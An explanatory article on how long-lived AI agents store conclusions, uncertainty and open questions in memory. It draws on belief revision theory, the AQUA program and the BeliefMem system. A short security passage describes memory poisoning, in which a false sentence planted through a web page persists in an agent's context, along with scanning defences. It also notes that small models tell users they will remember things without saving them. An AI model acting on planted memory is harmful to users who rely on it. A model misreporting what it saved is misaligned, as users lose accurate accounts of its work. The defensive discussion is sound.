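# Recording Open Questions and Knowledge Gaps in Long-Lived Agent Memory

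## What does a long-lived agent remember, and what gets lost?

Agent memory is the set of records that an AI agent keeps outside its language model, writes in one session and reads in later ones. These records let the agent continue a job over weeks or months, even though the model itself retains nothing between sessions. Most of them state conclusions, such as that a user prefers short answers, that a project's tests run with a certain command, or that a web service is down. The agent usually doesn't record how sure it was, what other explanations it considered, or where the conclusion came from, so in a later session it has little basis for telling a well-tested fact from a hasty guess.

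### Agents and their context windows

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent combines such a model with software that lets it act. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four modules: perception, which converts outside events into something the model can process; reasoning, where the model breaks down the task and plans; memory; and action, such as running a command or sending a request to a website. The agent repeats this cycle until it finishes. For example, a coding agent reads an error message, works out a likely cause, edits a file, runs the tests and reads the next error message.

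At each step, the model works from what training has fixed in its weights (the numbers that make up the network) and from its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model receives when it generates text. The context window is the most it can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has one of a million, enough for several long novels. A month of work can still overflow them, since every file the agent opens and every command's output takes up room. Often the agent loses its earlier context before the window fills, because the software starts each session with a fresh one. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes this behavior in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

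*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that longer context windows or summaries are enough for long-term memory. The computation needed for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the context's length, and models recall material in the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end. Summaries lose rare details. Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and summarizes its history as it goes. On the first day, someone tells it never to call the production database directly. By the end of the week, the history has been summarized at least three times, and an instruction that came up only once tends to drop out, however important it is.

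An agent could also remember things through changes to its model's weights, but this is slow and expensive, so agents keep notes. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the knowledge inside a model's weights from external stores that the model can query and from the persistent memory of agents. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 improves its output on long tasks by using its own notes.

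### The memory cycle

An entry is one stored item in agent memory, such as a fact, a lesson or a question. Entries go through a cycle of writing, maintenance, retrieval and use, which Du puts into two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x, perhaps a user's message or the result of a command. The function R retrieves the entries in the memory M that are relevant to x. Then π, typically the language model, chooses an action a based on the input, the retrieved entries and the current goals g. The function U updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. In a well-designed system, U appends new entries and also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

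*MEME* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, calls the stages of memory encoding, maintenance and retrieval, while the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls them formation, evolution and retrieval. An agent doesn't have to go through every stage at each step, so months can pass between write time, when it stores or changes an entry, and read time, when it retrieves the entry for use.

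Each of the two equations also affects the other. What the agent reads affects its actions, its actions affect what it observes, and its observations become the next entry. Du therefore warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a bad memory write. An agent sends requests to API X (an interface through which one program asks another for data or work), and several time out, meaning that no answer arrives within the allowed period. The agent stores the entry "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. An outage would explain the timeouts, but so would a rate limit (the provider's cap on how many requests a customer may send in a given time) or, if the server leaves unauthorised requests unanswered, an expired access key. The agent may be unable to tell these causes apart.

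### Three designs

How much of this episode the agent keeps depends on how its memory works. *MEME* sorts current systems into those that retrieve raw records, those that use a language model to process information before storing it, and those in which the agent manages its own files.

Raw retrieval keeps the original text and searches it later. In the version that *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) describes, a program cuts the transcript into 512-character chunks that overlap by 100 characters, keeps the markers for speaker turns and session times, and stores each chunk unchanged. No language model runs at write time. Hermes Agent, a product from Nous Research, also searches raw text. According to the company's *Persistent Memory*, it saves all sessions in a database, and a search returns the actual messages without summary or truncation. For API X, such a store would hold the timeouts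 themselves but no conclusion, and no question unless the agent happened to write one into the transcript. A later session has to find the passages and interpret them again, and the right passage may not resemble the query. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the useful record is a crash log from two sessions earlier.

Mem0, a memory service for AI agents, extracts facts instead. A language model reads each new stretch of conversation and saves what is worth keeping as separate records, which the system later ranks by meaning, by keywords and by the people or things they mention. Mem0's older algorithm then compared each candidate fact with the existing records and chose whether to add, update or delete. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that this step destroyed context, since overwriting sometimes erased key information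 from the original fact. The new algorithm only adds records, so if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both the old record and the new one. It also gives statements by the agent the same weight as statements by the user. The older algorithm would often ignore an agent's remark that it had booked a flight, and the change fixes that, but it also means that an agent's guess, such as "API X failed", would be given the same weight as something the user knows at first hand.

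An extractor's categories also affect the result. The extractor in *Fidelity Before Structure* has eight types of record: decision, to-do, key fact, reminder, insight, personal attribute, event and relationship. None of these is for questions, so a model that must file the timeouts under one of them will most likely produce a key fact or an insight. Each record carries a quotation from the source message and its position in the conversation, so the design does include provenance, meaning information about which source or earlier entries a belief came from.

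In a file-based design, the agent keeps its notes in text files and edits them as it works. Claude Code, for example, has an index file, MEMORY.md, and separate topic files. At the start of every conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is smaller, and the agent opens the topic files when it needs them. Claude decides what to save based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation.

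Hermes Agent also has a file of this kind, limited to 2,200 characters, or roughly 8 to 15 entries. Entries have to be short, and the examples in the documentation show what gets cut first. The example of an entry that is too verbose opens with a date and recounts what the user asked and what the agent then discovered, while the examples of good entries state only the facts. (Nous Research does show a dated entry for completed work, such as a database migration.) This advice is sensible for a file that the model reads in full every session, but following it removes the details that a later session would need to check the entry.

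Combining designs can reduce the loss. Hermes keeps its raw sessions alongside the short file. *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) describes a pattern from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the agent maintains a wiki of linked pages and a chronological log, and keeps the source documents unaltered next to them. Keeping the sources makes it possible to trace a page back to them, but doesn't record which passages the page is based on.

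### What "API X failed" leaves out

Suppose the timeouts came on 3 March, four of them within ten minutes, while the agent was importing a large batch of data.

The entry no longer records the alternatives. In Liao and colleagues' formal account, H(c) is the set of possible answers to an uncertain matter c, here the status of API X. An ideal memory would store a probability for each answer in H(c), but the usual memory stores only the most probable answer. An agent would store "API X failed" whether it gave an outage a probability of 99 percent or gave an outage 40 percent, a rate limit 35 percent and an expired key 25 percent. Nobody can recover these probabilities from the entry, and only new evidence can re-establish them.

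The source and the date are also lost. If a later session had the four requests and their error messages, it could notice that the requests came in a burst during a bulk import, which suggests a rate limit. Without a date, it also cannot tell whether the entry is an hour or five months old, which is most of what one would want to know about a service outage.

Finally, the entry doesn't record that any question was still open. A single request after an hour's pause would have tested the rate limit, and a look at the key's expiry date would have tested the key. Both checks are quick, but a later session is unlikely to make them because nothing in the memory suggests they are needed. That session may instead derive a lesson such as "avoid API X". The lesson is a dependent belief, an entry whose justification rests on another entry, and it can stay in place after somebody corrects the original.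 Even correcting the original has limited value. As Liao and colleagues point out, changing it to "API X is operational" replaces one flat conclusion with another, and the next temporary error reverses the change.

### Five conditions that look alike

A later session that checks its memory about API X can be in any of five situations, each calling for a different response.

| Condition | What the memory holds | What the agent has to do |
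|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | No entry on API X | Find out, if the task needs it |
| Open question | "Timeouts on 3 March: outage, rate limit or expired key? Retry after an hour" | Run the check, or choose an action that is safe under every answer |
| Conflict between entries | "API X failed" and "API X works" | Establish which is right, or whether each was right in its time |
| Stale belief | "API X failed", from a real outage that has since ended | Check the present state and replace the entry |
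| Source withdrawn | "API X failed", from a log that turned out to belong to another service | Look for other evidence and re-examine whatever depended on the entry |

A stored open question doesn't give an agent the answer, but it preserves the work of whoever narrowed down the possibilities and thought of a test. An empty result doesn't prove that the information never came up. The entry may sit below the 200th line of Claude Code's index, where the software does not load it, or it may never have been saved. Nous Research warns that small models often tell a user they will remember something without calling the tool that would save it. An agent that needs the missing information has a knowledge gap, whether or not a note records it.

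Entries that disagree may simply record a change over time. Mem0's store can keep both the New York and San Francisco records as long as something shows which came later. The newer one then supersedes the older as the current record of where the user lives. Without dates, the model can't tell a change from a real contradiction, and it has to choose between the entries somehow. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that Claude may pick one arbitrarily when two rules in their instruction files contradict each other.

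Staleness is easy to confuse with error, but a stale belief was justified when the agent wrote it. If API X was only limiting the agent's requests, then the agent stored an open question as a fact when it wrote "API X failed". That entry was never justified, so it isn't stale. An expiry date protects against staleness, but a session can still act on a hasty conclusion the next morning, before the entry expires.

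A properly settled fact can also become uncertain when something it depends on changes. *MEME* tests this in its Absence task, where one fact changes, no rule supplies the new value of a second fact that depended on it, and the correct answer about the second fact becomes "uncertain". For example, if a team moves to a different subscription for API X, the rate limit in its notes may no longer hold, and the notes do not contain the new one. The agent should then turn the old entry into an open question. In the benchmark's Deletion task, by contrast, a user asks the system to remove a fact, and the system should stop reporting it.

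When a source is withdrawn, the agent loses its reason for a belief that may still be true. If the log showing that API X was down on 3 March turns out to come from another service, API X may well have been down that day anyway. Whether the memory entry is also deleted depends on the system's design. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory entries in Claude's chat apps remain after the user deletes the conversation that produced them, although the user can delete each entry separately. In the older version of the feature, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary that served as memory.

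### Robustness and security

Later sessions tend to treat stored text as established, partly because of where it appears. Hermes puts its entries in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything the user writes. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, Claude treats its notes as context, not as enforced configuration, so the model can doubt them. But an entry like "API X failed" gives it no reason to. An agent that believes the entry stops calling the service, so it also stops collecting the evidence that could refute the entry. Liao and colleagues call this pattern self-reinforcing error.

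An attacker can exploit the same trust by getting one false sentence into the memory, say through a web page that the agent reads. That sentence can then appear in the model's context in every later session, after the page has left it. If the entry doesn't record its source, the agent cannot tell whether it came from the user or a stranger. Hermes scans new entries for signs of attack, such as embedded instructions or attempts to steal credentials, and users can turn on a setting that requires their approval for each write. But "API X failed" contains nothing suspicious for the scan to detect, even if it is false, and a user asked to approve it would need to know what the agent had observed in order to object.

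## What does belief revision theory say about keeping open questions?

An agent that stores only "API X failed" loses the question behind that belief. Belief revision theory, the branch of philosophical logic that studies how beliefs should change when new information arrives, also left out questions for about twenty years. Its standard model covers what an agent believes and how readily it would give up each belief. In 2006 Erik Olsson and David Westlund, philosophers at Lund University, proposed adding a research agenda, the set of questions the agent wants answered. Their rules specify exactly how a question narrows and closes as evidence comes in. They give much less guidance on which question should reopen when the agent withdraws an answer, and later work has concentrated on that problem.

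### The AGM model

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard model of belief revision, known as AGM, in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces the field to philosophers' work on how theories change and computer scientists' work on updating databases, including truth maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief.

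AGM represents beliefs as sentences. Cn(S) stands for everything that follows logically from a set of sentences S, and a belief set K contains all of its own consequences:

K = Cn(K)

Suppose K contains "API X is down" (d) and "if API X is down, the import fails" (d → f). Then K also contains "the import fails" (f), even if no one has drawn that conclusion. No real agent draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who supplied much of the framework in the 1970s, therefore interprets K as the set of sentences an agent is committed to believing, including many it doesn't actually believe.

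Three operations change a belief set. Expansion adds a sentence p, together with whatever then follows, and removes nothing:

K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p. The result is a part of K that no longer implies p and that has lost as little else as possible. Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the beliefs consistent, provided that p does not contradict itself. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations, by removing the negation of p and then adding p:

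K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Say the agent now finds that the import succeeded. To revise by ¬f it must first contract by f. Deleting that one sentence is not enough, because d and d → f together would imply it again, so one of them has to go too. Logic does not determine which. Gärdenfors proposed making the choice by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The notation p < q means that p is less entrenched than q, so the agent gives up p more readily. General rules tend to outrank single facts because they explain more. When an agent contracts by p, another belief q survives just when

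p < (p ∨ q)

where ∨ means "or" (the exception is a logical truth, which no contraction can remove). In the example, "f or (d → f)" is logically the same sentence as d → f, so the rule about imports survives if it outranks f. That leaves d to go. The agent then adds ¬f and, by closure, comes to believe that API X is not down.

### Are beliefs and their ranking enough?

Olsson and Westlund (2006), in *On the Role of the Research Agenda in Epistemic Change*, dispute the assumption that one can judge whether a change of mind was rational by looking only at the beliefs and their entrenchment before and after. They trace this assumption to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and offer three cases that they think it cannot handle, some stronger than others.

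In one example, you believe that Peter is on the other side of the globe and then see him walk into his office. Your beliefs conflict, and if you care where Peter is, you can't leave the conflict unresolved. Olsson and Westlund argue that beliefs and entrenchment can't naturally represent this urgency. But the conflict is visible in the belief set, so a rule such as "restore consistency at once" would need no list of questions. Representing your interest in where Peter is does need one, because someone who drops both beliefs and goes to look for him ends up with the same beliefs as someone who drops both and thinks no more about it. Olsson and Westlund's own model doesn't capture the urgency either, since it gives questions no priorities, an omission they acknowledge.

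Suppose you believe that the National Lottery is fair, and then you hear that the organizer's wife has won the top prize. Her win doesn't contradict fairness, but you stop taking it for granted. If you care about the matter, you should also commit to finding out whether the lottery is fair or rigged. Someone who dropped the belief out of boredom would have the same belief set, with neither "fair" nor "rigged" in it, but no such commitment. Belief sets also lack answers to countless questions that nobody has asked, so not every missing answer is an open question. An agent therefore needs something besides its beliefs to mark the questions it is pursuing.

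Open questions need their own rules for updating, because AGM handles them badly when they are stored as ordinary beliefs, such as "I don't know whether API X is limiting my requests". Many agents would store them this way by default, since their memory is a list of sentences. Friedman argues in *Belief Revision* that even postulates others had called beyond controversy become unreasonable once an agent has beliefs about its own epistemic state. Suppose the agent in the API X example learns that API X is limiting its requests. AGM tells an agent to remove nothing when new information is consistent with what it believes. The new information is consistent with "I don't know whether API X is limiting my requests", because one sentence is about the service and the other is about the agent. So the agent adds the answer and keeps the belief that it doesn't know.

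In the remaining case, an astronomer accepts a planetary theory T, makes observations that contradict it, and finds that T would fit with one more epicycle (a small circle added to a planet's path). Olsson and Westlund consider it legitimate to adopt the patched theory T′ if the astronomer also commits to looking for independent evidence for the epicycle. That seems right as a norm, including for a coding agent that explains away a failed test. But the case is weaker as an argument for their model, because their definition of a question excludes anything that the agent's beliefs already answer. Once the astronomer believes T′, "Is T′ true?" is closed, and so is any question about a future observation that T′ predicts. Olsson and Westlund notice a related tension with Levi's view that full belief leaves no room for doubt and so no reason to inquire. Either the commitment to look for evidence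 would have to be recorded somewhere other than the list of open questions, or the astronomer would have to accept T′ without fully believing it.

### The research agenda

Olsson and Westlund represent an epistemic state as a triple (K, E, A): a belief set K, an entrenchment ordering E and a research agenda A. They identify a question with the set of its possible answers, Q = {a₁, …, aₙ}. Such a set is a K-question, meaning a genuine question for someone who believes K, under two conditions:

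1. K entails that exactly one of the answers is true.
2. K does not narrow the matter further, so there is no smaller, non-empty selection of the answers such that K entails that the true one is among them.

Every question on the agenda must be a K-question. In the lottery example, {fair, rigged} qualifies once the agent has dropped its belief that the lottery is fair. An inconsistent belief set implies every sentence, so it violates condition 2 for any question with more than one answer. This is awkward in the Peter example, because "Where is Peter?" can enter the agenda only after a contraction has restored consistency.

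When the agent learns something new, the agenda has to change with K. Olsson and Westlund reject the rule of simply deleting a question when the agent learns one of its answers, for two reasons. First, the rule ignores partial answers. If the agent is asking whether an outage, a rate limit or an expired key caused the timeouts, and then finds that the key is valid, it has ruled out one answer but hasn't learned any of the three. The rule would leave an answer that the agent knows to be false in the question, which would then no longer satisfy condition 2. Second, deletion leaves no record of the question, so nobody can later tell a belief that the agent adopted to answer a question from one that it holds out of habit.

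Their alternative is truncation. When the agent learns a, it goes through each question Q on the agenda and removes the answers that its beliefs now exclude:

Q/a = {b ∈ Q : K ∪ {a} does not entail ¬b}

The truncated question is always a genuine question for the expanded beliefs. These beliefs still entail that exactly one of the original answers is true, so it must be one of those that remain. No smaller set of answers is sure to contain the true one, because the beliefs would then exclude one of the remaining answers, and truncation would already have removed it.

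An answered question stays on the agenda, reduced to a single answer, {a}. Olsson and Westlund call it settled. They suggest that beliefs that answer questions carry more informational value than others and may be more entrenched. To keep the distinction meaningful, they don't allow an agent to add a settled question directly. In agent memory, a similar marker would show a later session that "the cause was a rate limit" came from an inquiry rather than a passing remark. It would not show what the other possible answers had been, because truncation removes them.

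### Withdrawing the answer about API X

Take the timeouts of 3 March again, and suppose that the agent is sure they had exactly one of three causes.

| Event | Beliefs about the cause | Question on the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Requests time out during the import | One of the three | {outage, rate limit, expired key} |
| The agent finds that the key is valid | Not the key | {outage, rate limit} |
| A usage log shows too many requests | Rate limit, and so not an outage | {rate limit} |
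| The log turns out to belong to another account | The agent withdraws "rate limit" | Unclear |

After the withdrawal, K no longer entails that the cause was a rate limit, so {rate limit} fails condition 1 and leaves the agenda. Olsson and Westlund require the agent to replace it with a question that has "rate limit" among its answers. If the agent still trusts the key check and still believes that one of the three causes is right, it can ask {outage, rate limit}. If it read the key's status in the same log, it should withdraw that finding too, and the question becomes {outage, rate limit, expired key}. In either case, it can instead ask the bare question {rate limit, not rate limit}.

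They also propose a stricter postulate. When the agent withdraws an answer relative to a named rival, the new question must include both. If the rival is "outage", the postulate rules out the bare yes-or-no question. But someone has to name the rival, and "outage" is no longer on the agenda.

Contraction can go wrong here too. After reading the log, the agent believes both "not the key" and "not an outage". It checked the key but only inferred from the rate limit that there was no outage, and a belief set doesn't record that difference. If "not an outage" ranks above "one of the three causes is the right one", contraction keeps the first and gives up the second. The agent then continues to rule out an outage because of a log it has rejected. A dated note listing the three answers and what had ruled out each one would prevent this, but (K, E, A) describes only the present state and has no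 place for that history.

Withdrawing a belief can also remove questions. After blaming a rate limit, the agent may have asked whether the limit applies per minute, per hour or per day. That question presupposes a limit, so once the agent withdraws the belief, it has no reason to think that any of the answers is true. Olsson and Westlund give the example of whether god is evil or benevolent, a question that lapses for someone who stops believing in god. Such questions leave the agenda automatically in their model, but they stay in a notes file until somebody deletes them.

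### Enqvist and Genot

In *Contraction in Interrogative Belief Revision*, Sebastian Enqvist (2010) took up the problem that Olsson and Westlund had left largely open. Enqvist requires that an agent's long-term research interests stay fixed while its beliefs change, and that giving up a belief can open up new and fruitful hypotheses to investigate.

One difficulty is that two different sets of answers can amount to the same question until the agent loses a belief. While the agent is sure that the cause was either an outage or a rate limit, {outage, rate limit} and {outage, no outage} are equivalent. Once it doubts this, they become different questions, and evidence against an outage is no longer equally good evidence for a rate limit. Enqvist illustrates this with an invented case modeled on the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A calculation showing that a supposed planet is too small to cause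 the anomaly is evidence against the planet, but it supports the rival hypothesis equally well only for someone very sure that there is no other explanation.

Enqvist's "combination strategy", which he credits to Olsson, takes every combination of the original answers being true or false and keeps those that the current beliefs allow. For any consistent set of beliefs, the result is a proper question. Simpler rewordings don't guarantee this. Changing each answer to "this one and none of the others" prevents overlap but may leave some possibilities uncovered, while changing each to "none of the others" improves coverage but may let the answers overlap.

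Three possible causes give eight combinations. The agent's initial belief that exactly one cause is real leaves three of them, the key check leaves two, and the log leaves one. If the agent keeps the list of causes fixed and works out the question afresh after each change of belief, withdrawing the answer reopens the question without anyone having to remember the rejected alternatives. Enqvist calls a set that generates a question in this way a "topic". The reopened question may even include possibilities that were never on the agenda, such as an outage and an expired key at once, or none of the three causes. This is an improvement, but it still depends on the contraction, since an agent that wrongly keeps "not an outage" will go on leaving out every combination with an outage in it. Enqvist's doctoral thesis, *Interrogative Belief Revision* (2011), returned to contraction and revision, and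 interprets the whole theory through what Enqvist calls epistemic strategies.

Emmanuel Genot, also at Lund, starts from what an inquirer plans to do. In *Extensive Questions* (Genot, 2009), a research question is a blueprint for a research strategy. For API X, the strategy might be to check the key first and, if it is valid, to look for an outage before testing the rate limit. Genot gives a unified account of how agendas change and proves it equivalent to Olsson's, so it doesn't yield better agendas in the cases both cover. Genot argues that it clarifies the idea of a minimal change to a question and can extend to cases that the original theory could not handle. A plan may appeal to someone designing a memory because it includes the next check to make, which a set of answers does not.

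### What the formalism takes for granted

The model requires the agent to know a finite list of possible answers in advance. Olsson and Westlund admit that people often ask questions without any idea of what the answer might be, and a more realistic model would have to allow for that. For example, a coding agent could ordinarily ask "Why has the build become slow?" without having such a list. Adding "something else" makes any list complete, but truncation can only remove answers, so it can't split "something else" into a network fault and whatever is left. *Toward a dynamic logic of questions* (2012) treats raising, refining and resolving an issue as separate events, which is closer to how such an inquiry develops.

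Logical closure causes a different problem. Suppose one entry gives the key's expiry date as 1 March, and another notes that the server ignores requests with expired keys. Together they explain the timeouts of 3 March. The question is therefore closed in the theory, even though a real agent that has never read the two entries together still has it open. Computing the consequences is impractical for a large memory. Almeida and Casals (2026) report in *From Doyle to AGM* that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in the worst case. They also find little guidance in AGM theory on how to obtain an entrenchment ordering from users, data or experts, although the API X example depends on that ordering.

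A belief set also does not record its sources. One AGM postulate, Recovery, requires that an agent that removes a belief and then adds it back regains everything it lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. You read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel, so you stop believing that she had a child. If a reliable source later tells you that she did have a child, Recovery would also restore your belief that she had a son and a daughter, even though its only source was the novel. *The game of Inquiry* (Genot, 2009) explicitly represents several sources of answers and uses them to discuss this postulate.

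### AQUA's suspended questions

Two decades before Olsson and Westlund's paper, the computer scientist Ashwin Ram was working on AQUA, short for "Asking Questions and Understanding Answers", a program that kept its questions from one reading to the next (Ram, 1987). It read newspaper stories about terrorism and tried to explain why the people in them acted as they did. Ram called its questions knowledge goals, meaning things for the program to learn.

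Ram (1993), in *AQUA*, describes a question record with two parts. One specifies the minimum that would count as an answer. The other specifies the task that needs the answer, which determines what the program does when the answer arrives. If AQUA found no answer in memory, it suspended the task and stored the question where the answer would go. Any fact later stored there would bring up the question, so the program didn't have to search a list.

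In one run, AQUA processed a story about a boy whom terrorists had recruited for a suicide car bombing. It generated the question of whether the boy had believed the mission would kill him, found nothing about his beliefs, and suspended the explanation that depended on the answer. According to a later sentence, someone had told the boy that the bombing would not harm him. AQUA matched this sentence to the stored question, restarted the explanation and inferred that he had not known he would die.

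AQUA could also keep a question after a story ended. After processing a story about a boy blackmailed by terrorists, it still had the question of what a bomber could want more than his or her own life. A later story, about a girl whose family terrorists had threatened, provided an answer, which was the wish to protect one's family. That story left AQUA with the question of why family ties should matter more than life.

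For API X, a record like this would list the cause of the timeouts as the missing information and resuming the import as the task that depends on it. If the agent came across the provider's email about new rate limits weeks later during unrelated work, it would be reminded of the question. This kind of matching is harder now than it was in Ram's program, AQUA, which had about 700 concepts with labeled slots, so each answer had a definite place to go. Notes in ordinary prose have no such slots, and a similarity search can miss the connection. Ram also recognized that storing and matching questions takes resources, and that having too many could make the relevant ones hard to find.

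AQUA limited the number of questions and hypotheses it kept by deleting the competing ones once it had an answer, on the reasoning that they were then less likely to be useful. Truncation discards the same material. If the answer later proved wrong, AQUA would have to work out the alternatives again.

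## How can a memory keep several possible answers?

Two memory systems from 2026 keep the competing answers that truncation and AQUA discard. Liao and colleagues, who described the "API X failed" problem, built BeliefMem, which stores each candidate answer with a score and shows them all to the acting model (the model that chooses the agent's next action or reply). *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) introduces the Uncertainty-aware Adaptive Profile Manager (UAPM), which keeps unconfirmed interpretations in a buffer that the acting model never reads. Each system did better overall than the alternatives its developers tested, but the two were tested on different tasks and with different models. Other experiments give some support both to showing doubts to the acting model and to hiding them.

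### The belief state behind BeliefMem

Liao and colleagues treat the agent as working in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The world has a true state s that the agent never sees directly. It only receives observations o, such as error messages, and takes actions a. Its belief state is the probability of each possible state, given everything it has observed and done so far:

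bₜ(s) = Pr(sₜ = s | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

An agent that knows these probabilities can choose its actions as well as one that remembers the whole history. Since no agent could list every possible state of the world, Liao and colleagues split the state into attributes, such as the status of API X, each with a set of possible answers. In their ideal memory, the probabilities of each attribute's answers add up to 1, because exactly one answer is true, as in a K-question.

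Even this is impractical when new answers keep appearing, so BeliefMem relaxes the ideal in two ways. It stores only answers that at least one observation has supported, and it scores each answer separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. For example, "outage" and "rate limit" could both score 0.9.

A language model extracts the candidates from a session as a list of short records, each with a subject, a statement about it, references to the supporting passages, and a number for how strongly the session supports the statement. If a record covers something new, BeliefMem adds it (the Add operation). If it supports a conclusion already in memory, BeliefMem attaches the new evidence to that entry and raises its score (Merge). In their published extraction prompt, Liao and colleagues ask for 14 to 20 such records whenever a session contains enough material, but they don't ask for rival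 explanations. So after the timeouts, "rate limit" would enter the memory only if the model happened to include it.

At read time, BeliefMem ranks attributes by how similar they are to the current situation and how recently they were updated. It returns up to four candidates for each attribute, along with their scores. An attribute that hasn't been updated recently ranks lower, but its candidates keep their scores.

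### Noisy-OR updating

Let p be the current score of a candidate and d the strength of a new observation in its favor, both between 0 and 1. BeliefMem's update is known as the noisy-OR rule:

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The remaining doubt about the candidate is 1 − p, and each supporting observation multiplies that doubt by 1 − d. A cap of 0.99 keeps any candidate from becoming certain. When an observation supports a different answer for the same attribute, BeliefMem resets the old candidate's score to 0.25 and archives the previous score.

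Suppose the model gives each of the four timeouts on 3 March a strength of 0.7 as evidence that API X is down.

| Event | Score of "API X is down" | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| First timeout | 0.70 | Starting score |
| Second timeout | 0.91 | 1 − 0.30 × 0.30 |
| Third timeout | 0.973 | 1 − 0.09 × 0.30 |
| Fourth timeout | 0.99 | 1 − 0.027 × 0.30 = 0.9919, above the cap |
| A request succeeds | 0.25 | Reset |
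| Another timeout | 0.775 | 1 − 0.75 × 0.30 |

Ten minutes of errors are enough to reach the cap because BeliefMem counts every timeout in full. The timeouts in a burst probably share one cause, so after the first, the next three add very little evidence. If the system had recorded the burst as a single observation, the score would have stayed at 0.70.

Noisy-OR also ignores how well the rival answers explain an observation. A rate limit predicts timeouts during a bulk import about as well as an outage does. If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them unchanged, no matter how much evidence arrives. Noisy-OR still pushes "API X is down" towards 0.99 as the timeouts accumulate.

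Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, studied double counting in memories that several agents share, where entries that paraphrase one source can look like independent support for its claim. They built test cases in which such copies outnumbered the entries that supported the right answer. Their system estimates which entries share a source and averages the support within each group, so that copies add no weight. On one benchmark, majority voting found the right answer in 33.5 percent of these cases, and their system found it in 71.2 percent. An agent with its own memory could often do something simpler, such as storing all the errors from one import as one observation.

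### What the scores leave out

BeliefMem starts each new candidate at a score between 0.7 and 0.9, raising the model's own estimate to 0.7 if it is lower. If an agent gave an outage a probability of 40 percent, a rate limit 35 percent and an expired key 25 percent, BeliefMem would store all three at 0.70 and lose the differences that this kind of memory should preserve. Liao and colleagues say the scores are confidence values for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities, so candidates with a score of 0.9 won't necessarily be right nine times out of ten.

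Even a well-calibrated score would not show how much evidence lies behind it. One head in two coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50 percent chance of heads. For someone who started with no view about the coin, one more head raises the estimate to 60 percent after two tosses, but only to about 51 percent after 40. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models account for this difference. Nine open-weight models received the results of 64 tosses, followed by new tosses, and the researchers measured how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to each model. The correct value is 64, but the models' values ranged from 20 to 53 when they read the full sequence of tosses, and from 9 to 151 when they read a summary of the counts. When a model first reasoned its way to the counts and wrote them out, the value was between 58 and 67, whether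 it had read the sequence or the summary. So an agent that stores "four timeouts" next to the score may also have to restate that evidence before it updates the score.

The reset is crude as well. One contrary observation lowers a candidate's score to 0.25, whether it was 0.71 or 0.99 and however good the contrary evidence is. In the example, one successful request makes "API X works" the leading candidate, and the next timeout resets it to 0.25 and puts "API X is down" back in front. More generally, no score ever falls below 0.25, so if each observation supports only one answer, the most recently supported answer always has the highest score. BeliefMem's ranking can therefore flip as easily as the flat entries that Liao and colleagues criticize, though it keeps the losing answer and its earlier scores visible. Their rule also gives no sensible result for a timeout that supports both an outage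 and a rate limit, since the timeout would count both for and against each answer.

### How well BeliefMem performed

Liao and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI models from 2024, and on Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from 2025. All three are well behind current models, which may be better at noticing alternatives without help from the memory or at using the alternatives it provides.

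LoCoMo is a benchmark of questions about conversations that span up to 35 sessions. BeliefMem's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, was 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini and 42.9 with GPT-4o. Mem0 came second, scoring 39.7 with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it, but Mem0's developers had reported 41.0, which would reduce BeliefMem's lead to 1.4 points.

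In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent types commands to find, clean, heat or cool objects and put them in the right place. Liao and colleagues filled each system's memory from recordings of expert runs. BeliefMem completed 59.9 percent of the tasks with 1,500 recordings and 58.7 percent with all 3,000. The best of the other systems, ReadAgent, which stores the gist of what it reads, completed 54.0 percent with 3,000 recordings. An agent with no memory completed 22 percent. But BeliefMem's results varied considerably with the number of recordings. With 2,000, it completed 53.3 percent, slightly less than ReadAgent did with 3,000.

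To find out what produced the gains, Liao and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Version of BeliefMem | LoCoMo F1 (GPT-4o-mini) | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates, with scores | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| All candidates, scores hidden | 28.5 | 51.8% |
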